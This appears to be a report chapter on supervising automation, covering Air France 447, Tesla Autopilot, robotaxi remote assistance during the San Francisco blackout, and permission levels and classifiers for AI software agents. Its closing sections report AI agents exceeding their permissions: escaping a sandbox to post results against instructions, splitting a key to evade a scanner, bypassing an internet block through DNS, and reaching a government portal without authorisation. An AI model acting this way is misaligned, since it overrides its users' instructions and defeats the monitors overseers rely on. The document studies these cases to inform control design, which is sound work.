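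Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that changes level during a task. Changes triggered by the person's state, such as high workload, had the best results, followed by changes triggered by events. Changes triggered by falling performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, partly because people could experience them as a reprimand. The evidence is weak because Johnson gives only approximate effects, and the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all have exactly the same width, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Chiou's good results also came from a performance trigger, the type that did worst in Johnson's analysis.

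For a machine in trouble, the direction of the change matters more than these averages. Only the operator can raise the grocery robot's authority, and this rule has the further advantage of making her look at the situation before the robot goes back to working alone.

### Air France 447: the protections had gone

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received inconsistent readings.

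| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect, and the controls change from normal to alternate law. One co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
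| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and is in a stall. |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

In alternate law, the computers no longer stopped a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall. The controls still felt much the same, and the automatic trim kept adjusting the tail to hold the nose up, so the pilot did not feel the growing resistance that would have warned him in a simpler aircraft.

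The BEA listed several possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning, including the difficulty of recognising alternate law and of understanding that it lacked stall protection. The crew may also have taken the first brief warnings for false alarms, or mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast. The BEA could not establish what the flying pilot believed. His colleague had named the law aloud within seconds, so the crew may well have known the mode's name without understanding what it now allowed them to do.

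The displays made matters worse. They gave the crew no clear message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared, and at times it showed nose-up guidance. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data from the sensors that detect a stall, so the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned.

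Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The aircraft had been flying level, so holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would probably have kept it safe until then. The BEA studied 13 similar airspeed failures on other flights. Those crews kept control, though there was little sign they had used the official procedure. Neither co-pilot on Air France 447 had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude.

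The design of the degraded modes also contributed. One fault took away the airspeed readings, the autopilot and the stall protection at once, and left a startled pilot flying the aircraft. An intermediate mode that automatically held pitch and thrust would not have needed airspeed, and could have given the crew time to work out what had failed. The crew would have to be able to take over from it easily, because holding pitch and thrust could be wrong in a climb or near the ground.

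### Supervised driving and driver monitoring

Drivers of Level 2 cars do the same kind of supervising with far less training. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
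|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver's own input had inadvertently switched Autopilot off | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of these for at least 10. That is longer than most drivers need to respond to a takeover request. The last group looks like mode confusion, in which a driver nudges the wheel and does not realise that the car has stopped steering. However, the regulator's category does not establish what each driver believed.

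The regulator concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system drivers could use so freely. Its figures are not adjusted for distance driven, so they do not show whether Autopilot makes crashes more likely overall. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. After crashes in updated cars, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the changes worked.

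In October 2025 it began another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the company's Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. Investigators are examining, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. Even a driver who is watching the road may not be able to stop a car that turns suddenly into oncoming traffic.

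Steering-wheel sensors are a poor measure of attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, followed 14 drivers who used Autopilot for a month. The drivers soon learned to respond to the first reminder, often by moving the wheel slightly, and escalated warnings fell by about two-thirds after the first week. The drivers may have become more attentive or only learned how to stop the reminders.

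Regulators now also require cars to monitor where drivers are looking, although a camera cannot detect whether they understand what they see. United Nations Regulation No. 171, on systems that a driver must supervise, requires a warning after at most 5 seconds of looking away. The European Union's separate rules for distraction warnings, which have covered all new cars since July 2026, set a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h when the driver looks down, for example at a phone. A car at 90 km/h travels 88 metres in that time.

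### Rules for displays and training

| Rule | Basis | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the supervisor carry out part of the action | Better recovery in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* | In simulations; whether it matters for trained crews is in dispute |
| Show what the machine is doing and why | Better results in Johnson's pooled studies | In many simulations, with effects that vary |
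| Show which protections a change of mode has removed | Air France 447 | Follows from the accident; needs its own test |
| Treat missing data as a fault, and never as a reason to silence an alarm | Air France 447 | Follows from the accident; needs its own test |
| Let trainees see the automation fail | Fewer people followed wrong advice, according to Manzey and colleagues | In laboratory experiments with students |
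| Practise sudden drops to a lower mode, with manual control | BEA recommendations | Harder to test, because trainees expect a surprise |
| Check the driver's eyes as well as her hands | Autopilot crash findings | Cameras detect glances; their effect on crashes is less certain |

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) adds that displays must explain even automation that is working as designed, because it can still surprise a crew. In a talk for NASA, Wickens asked whether making automation's behaviour visible might be a "free lunch" that improves recovery without giving up the benefits of automation. That may be too hopeful for a busy display, where each added item competes for attention.

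For the grocery robot, the second and third rules mean that the operator's screen should show both the proposed path and the reason for the change to supervised control. She learns more from a message such as "Position unknown: robot cannot choose a route" than from "Supervised control". Her training should include proposals that look reasonable but are wrong, such as a path across a cycle lane that the robot has mistaken for pavement.

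The control centre can keep staging errors after training, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If an operator answers 200 requests per shift and four of them are staged errors, she will see 100 staged errors in 25 shifts, enough to measure a true miss rate of 10 percent to within about 6 percentage points. The robot must discard any approval of a staged move, and the operator should learn immediately that she missed an error. If her miss rate rises towards the end of a shift, the centre should shorten her shifts before relying on any new alert.

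## Staffing supervised control for many machines

A supervisor who looks after one machine has trouble staying attentive. When she looks after dozens, several may need help at once, and some have to wait. Driverless taxi companies already share their remote staff among many cars, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 produced more requests than one company's staff could answer.

### Advice and remote driving

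In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over the data link.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a truck follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's reply describes a typical exchange, in which a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends its plan to the assistance centre. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and does not proceed if it detects an object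 in its path.

Delay matters much more in remote driving, because the driver has to react to what she sees. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 48 km/h travels 4 metres in that time. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

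In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) rejects the companies' distinction. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The distinction still helps a designer decide how much delay is tolerable, but it is a poor guide to authority because an assistant who never touches the controls may still decide whether the car moves.

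### What Waymo and Tesla told the Senate

The table compares Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026 with Tesla's letter of 26 March.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of remote staff | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Advise the car, change its path or nudge it a short distance |
| Remote driving | Never | Only after everything else has failed |
| Speed limits | 2 mph (3 km/h) for a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then at most 10 mph (16 km/h) |
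| Staff on duty | About 70 worldwide, for a fleet of more than 3,000 | No figure |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Median one-way delay | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No figure |

Tesla's arrangement lets a remote operator move a car out of a dangerous place without waiting for a crew. The car must first check the quality of the connection and its own condition. At 10 mph, a car travels about 45 centimetres for every 100 milliseconds of delay, so nobody outside the company can judge whether that speed is slow enough without knowing the delay.

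Waymo's tool also comes close to remote driving, since a specially trained agent prompts the car to creep forward at fixed steering angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 2 mph would travel about 27 centimetres before it could respond to what the agent saw.

Waymo's totals work out at about 43 cars per assistant. The true ratio, which Waymo withheld as confidential, is probably lower because some cars will be parked or charging. Each request goes to any free assistant certified for that type of question, who returns to the pool after answering. Assistants do not watch particular cars. According to the letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars settle the vast majority of their questions before the answer arrives.

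An outsider can't judge whether 70 people are enough without knowing how often the cars need remote help. All seven companies refused to disclose this, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

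### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's lawyer says in the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that the company had designed these checks early on, with a bias towards requesting confirmation, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

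The company's account of the timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing with the commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and the city's comes from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble. | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way. | City |
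| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. | City |
| 5:32 pm | Crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. | City |
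| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars. | City |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. The state's definition covers only stops in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that its count also includes ordinary traffic delays, so it doesn't measure the cars' effect on traffic.

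The 96 percent figure does not measure how long the cars were stopped. It would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA put manual retrievals at 63 or more, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked public transport in seven of them, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents.

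The city warns that its counts are too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. The three delays to fire and ambulance crews are better evidence than the totals, because each has a time, a place and a named obstruction.

Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. In its filing, it states that cars waited at dark signals until an assistant handled their requests. In its letter to Markey two weeks later, it emphasises that the cars keep making decisions while they wait and usually resolve their requests themselves. Both accounts can be true of different requests, but at dark signals the cars blocked the road by waiting.

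Soon after the blackout, Smith listed several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their data links or rejected every suggestion the assistants made. The company might also have sorted and assigned the requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. He added that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

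An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025. During another emergency, the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, with exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that it need not address the event in its new rules.

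### How a backlog stops a fleet

A hypothetical example shows why the trouble began so suddenly. A company has 800 vehicles on the road and 20 supervisors. Each request takes a supervisor 30 seconds, so the 20 of them can answer 40 requests a minute.

Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *Z* the minutes a vehicle drives between requests, and *R* the minutes from a request to its answer. Each vehicle makes one request every *Z* + *R* minutes, so the fleet makes *N*/(*Z* + *R*) requests a minute. Once the supervisors are always busy, this must equal the number they can answer, *X*, which gives

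*R* = *N*/*X* − *Z*

On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends a request once every 40 minutes. The fleet sends about 20 requests a minute, half of what the staff can handle. If the requests are independent of each other, fewer than 1 in 200 have to wait for a free supervisor.

When the power fails, each vehicle sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving. The response time becomes 800/40 − 5 = 15 minutes. Each vehicle drives for 5 minutes and waits for 15, so 600 of the 800 vehicles are stopped at any moment.

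| Driving time between requests | Response time | Vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |
| 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 720 |

The staff can just keep up, and few vehicles have to stop for long, if each vehicle makes a request no more than about once every 20 minutes. If requests are more frequent, the extra ones join a queue, which grows quickly. If all 800 vehicles begin to ask every 5 minutes, half of them are standing still after about five and a half minutes, so a manager who waits for complaints from the public will act too late.

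The calculation leaves out effects that increase or reduce the supervisors' workload. Stopped vehicles block others, which then ask for help too, and congestion makes each question harder to answer. But a vehicle that works out the answer while it waits can drive on and cancel its request. The software has to remove cancelled requests promptly, or supervisors will spend time on questions that no longer matter.

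With a 15-minute wait, the supervised mode also doesn't meet the earlier condition for being worthwhile, because the loss from waiting is greater than what the request can save.

### Why average demand is the wrong basis for staffing

If requests are independent and 20 are expected per minute, there will be between about 11 and 29 in most minutes, so a staff that can answer 40 per minute has ample spare capacity. The relative variation shrinks as the fleet grows, so a larger company seems to need fewer supervisors per vehicle.

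A blackout leaves hundreds of vehicles facing the same problem at the same time. Snow that hides the kerbs, a faulty software update or a street festival would do the same. Enlarging the fleet does not smooth out this peak in demand for operators, because each added vehicle meets the same unlit traffic signals.

These events raise the yearly average by only 0.4 percent if they last five hours a year at eight times the normal demand. Staffing for that average, or even for the busiest hour of an ordinary week, would leave most of the fleet stopped during the blackout. The designer should list the events that could affect many vehicles together, calculate the response time for each, and check whether the same event would also remove supervisors or data links, since a power cut can do both.

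Sharing supervisors among cities helps when a problem affects only one city. Waymo's letter describes four centres that can take over each other's work. But a shared pool can also make cars in an unaffected city wait behind hundreds of requests from the blackout.

### Four remedies

The table applies each remedy alone to the invented fleet, with one request per vehicle after every 5 minutes of driving.

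| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the most urgent tenth of requests first | Urgent answers in about half a minute, others in 16.6 minutes | 600 vehicles still stand still |
| Add 20 reserve supervisors | Answers in 5 minutes, 400 vehicles standing | They must start work within minutes |
| Let vehicles settle seven of every eight questions themselves | Back to one request every 40 minutes | Nobody reviews those decisions |
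| Withdraw 580 vehicles | The other 220 get prompt answers | The withdrawn vehicles need a safe place to go |

A priority queue cannot shorten the average wait, but it can put the most urgent cars first. A car that blocks an ambulance should come before one beside an empty kerb. The software therefore needs data on where each car is and what is behind it, and has to accept reports from the emergency services. Those reports need their own staff. In San Francisco, the hotline was overloaded at the same time as the assistants, so callers who knew which cars were in the way had to wait on hold.

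Reserve staff are expensive when they are needed only a few hours a year. Answering all 800 vehicles promptly would take at least 73 supervisors, nearly four times the usual number. A smaller reserve can help if its members are already at work on something they can drop, such as training or reviewing recordings. People who have to travel in or log on from home will probably start after the queue has formed.

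Local permission lets the vehicle proceed without asking, under conditions written in advance. For a dark signal, the conditions could be that the control centre has marked the area as blacked out, the map shows a signal at the junction, the vehicle can see every approach, and nobody is directing traffic by hand. The control centre then makes one decision about the area instead of hundreds about single junctions. Waymo's new way of marking a blackout region appears to work this way. But a mistake in the conditions now affects every vehicle, so the conditions need testing beforehand against recordings of real outages.

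Withdrawing vehicles early reduces service less than it might seem. In the invented blackout, only 200 of the 800 vehicles are moving at any moment. If the company withdraws 580 and properly supervises the remaining 220, about 200 are still moving. The 580 had provided almost no service and had obstructed the roads. The robotaxi company Zoox describes a similar rule in its letter to Markey. It says that when its assistants have too much to do, it makes fewer cars available, brings in more assistants or moves work to another centre.

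The withdrawal has to begin before the queue forms, because a vehicle returning to the depot may have to cross more dark junctions and send a request about each one. Parking nearby avoids most of those junctions. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and reports to the city peaked in the following two hours. A company could set the triggers in advance, for example to stop taking new passengers when the response time exceeds one minute and to park empty vehicles when it exceeds two.

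Local permission and early withdrawal deserve priority because they reduce the number of questions. The other two are still needed for the questions that remain.

The grocery robot's time limits create a further queue, for recovery crews. Suppose snow hides the kerbs and 600 robots ask for help at about the same time. Most requests go unanswered for 30 seconds, so the robots hold position, and after 15 minutes the control centre has to send a crew to each of them. If ten crews each need 20 minutes per robot, the last robot waits 20 hours. The robots should therefore stay at the shop when snow is forecast, and those already out should be allowed to wait in a doorway or return along the path they have just travelled.

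### A wrong answer about a school bus

Staff can give wrong answers even when there are enough of them and the queue is short. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes a case from Austin, Texas, in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop on that road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and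 nobody crashed.

The board has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after the federal road safety regulator began looking into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that the connection was delayed or that the agent had no US driving licence. The board's account contains no evidence of either. The agent was in the United States, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

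The assurance is weakest for questions of this kind. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can check the path against what its sensors detect. But when the car sends a question about whether a bus's signals are active, its software has no confident estimate of its own, so it cannot reliably catch a wrong answer. A single case does not show how often assistants answer wrongly, and the companies publish no error rates.

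A designer can make such mistakes less likely to cause harm. The car could stay put whenever a stop arm is extended, whatever the assistant answers. It could also require a second person to agree before it passes anything that might be a school bus, although two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. If the two disagree, the car should wait, because a minute's delay behind a bus does far less harm than hitting a child.

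Second opinions take supervisors' time, so the designer has to include them in the queue calculation. She should also be careful about rewarding speed. Waymo's letter lists correctness and handling time as measures of an agent's performance. In the invented fleet, cutting each answer from 30 seconds to 15 would double the number of answers supervisors can give and reduce the blackout wait from 15 minutes to 5. But if supervisors save those seconds by looking less closely at the picture, vehicles will get moving sooner but on worse answers. The control centre should therefore measure errors during the busiest hours separately, and withdraw vehicles before it asks anyone to answer faster.

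## Setting levels of authority for software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Unlike the grocery robot, whose designer can test each of its few moves, an agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer's owner could do from the keyboard. It may also act dozens of times while a person reads one request. Most of its actions are harmless or easy to undo, but some cannot be undone, such as sending an email or erasing the only backup.

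A software agent can pause more easily than a car because it doesn't block traffic while it waits. If it asks for approval and gets no reply overnight, it can safely treat the silence as a refusal. The designer must still decide when the agent should wait, and can't base that on the agent's stated confidence, because language models often overestimate their chances of success.

### Five levels based on the user's role

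*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. The user is usually a person but can be another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Runs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
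| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice | Pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

Level 5 authority is binary because the user can only let the agent run or shut it off. Like Goodrich's robots, an agent that drops to a lower level needs more of the user's time.

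Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability and its tools. An agent with only a calculator might run unattended for months, while one with many tools might stop often for feedback. A designer can therefore reduce an agent's authority either by involving a person or by removing tools, which works even if nobody is paying attention.

The three researchers propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, given its tools and surroundings. To find an agent's level, they would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add more help in each round until it succeeded often enough. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, but not how much damage it would do without help. An agent that finished every task but deleted a customer's files along the way could still rate as level 5.

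### Permissions for each kind of action

A single level of authority is also too coarse for an agent that reads files and moves money in the same task, so the designer can set a rule for each kind of action. The limits in this example are invented.

| Action | In normal operation | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Alone, from sources listed for the task | Alone, from the same sources |
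| Reversible changes | Alone, after an automatic backup | Drafts only |
| Spending | Alone up to £40 per payment and £200 per task; otherwise with approval | None |
| Deletion | Alone, into a store that keeps items for 30 days; only a person can erase them | None |
| Outside communication | With approval of the text and recipients | None |

Suppose snow strands the grocery robots and 40 orders go undelivered. The next morning, an employee asks an agent to sort them out.

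| Step | Actions | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders | 40 | The agent acts alone |
| Rebook the orders that can go out again | 34 | The agent acts alone, and the old schedule stays available |
| Refund the orders that have spoiled | 6 | The agent makes five refunds, totalling £110, and asks about one of £85 |
| Remove the failed bookings | 40 | The agent moves them to the 30-day store |
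| Email the customers | 40 | The employee approves one text and one list of recipients |

The agent takes 160 actions and makes two requests for approval. If it had to ask about every action, the employee would get 160 requests and would probably stop reading them. If the payment service starts returning errors halfway through the refunds, the agent switches to the permissions in the right-hand column of the table. It can still read the orders and draft the emails, so the employee returns to find useful work done and a list of what remains.

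The software that runs the tools should apply these rules, because an agent may misclassify its own actions. The software should also classify each action by its effects. If changing a booking automatically sends the customer a text message, the change counts as external communication and needs approval.

Where an agent sends data can matter as much as the action itself. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that reviews each action proposed by Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. When the agent proposes uploading code, the classifier checks whether the code would go to a public, private or trusted place. In the article's example from inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it.

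Agents' read access also needs limits. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal in June 2026. It opened both public and private files, though the authorities said these contained no individual personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident nearly two months later.

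Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports another case, in which agents took public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. A rule that covered only secret information would not have applied.

### Putting an agent on hold

An agent is in hold position when it makes no new tool calls, a record of its work is saved, no transaction is half finished, and its tools no longer accept its credentials (passwords and keys).

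The order of these steps matters. Suppose the agent has told the payment service to refund a customer £30 but has not yet recorded the refund. If the company suspends every credential at once, the record stays wrong, and the next agent to read it may pay again. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. The software that runs the tools rejects new calls from the agent.
2. It saves the agent's plan, its log and a list of open transactions.
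3. A separate program, with its own credentials, asks each service what actually happened, then completes or reverses each transaction.
4. The company suspends the agent's credentials.

If the agent may be misusing its credentials, or an attacker may control it, the company should suspend those credentials first, even though this makes the clean-up messier. Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent has sent a wrong email, the best remaining step is to send a correction, which a person should approve.

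Ending the agent's process is faster than this procedure, but it may leave a good deal running.

| What can survive | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests already sent | A mail service is halfway through 40 emails | Cancelling the batch at the mail service |
| Queued or scheduled jobs | A deletion is due at midnight | Emptying the queue |
| Other processes | The agent has started a second agent | Ending every process it started, on every machine |
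| Credentials | A key also works from another computer | Revoking the key at the service that accepts it |
| Automatic restarts | A monitoring program restarts anything that crashes | Turning off the restart first |

Agents use ordinary features of computer systems such as nested sessions and job queues. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions a model that opened a nested session of a coding agent to reach a tool. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to end many processes and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier caught the commands before they ran. Ending an agent's process does not necessarily remove the jobs it has already queued.

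Ending the process can also destroy the agent's record of what it had started. The agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, so after a hold somebody should check the services' own records and try one of the old keys to confirm that it fails.

### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used these controls in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new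 users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions suggest that many were ordinary steering. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

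On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent's questions therefore help show what the user wants, but they don't replace a rule that makes it stop before a dangerous action.

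Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to classify the sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and rated 0.8 percent of them, about 8,000, irreversible. Some were probably tests, and the researchers could not see whether a person reviewed the results later. The study also does not show whether users interrupted in time to prevent harm.

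A later experiment gives more direct evidence about approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests. A research vendor hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then tested its classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
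|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it compares different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

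The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. More importantly, Anthropic does not report how often its classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred a different approach, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones. The single request about 40 emails in the earlier example has the same advantage.

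Too many permission requests can also lead people to remove supervision altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This sends the sessions with the most problems to human reviewers, who caught fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in the experiment. People may be more alert when requests are rare, but a designer who cannot rely on that should put the agent on hold instead.

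The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely defeated attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

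### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI staff had told the model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task instructions required a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results publicly. In another task, a scanner blocked an access key, so the model split the key into two pieces that the scanner did not detect.

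OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look acceptable alone. The monitor can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

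The evidence for this graded return is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, but it did not report a rate. It rated all the missed actions as low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and did no damage only because it timed out.

The September pause was much wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access by using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

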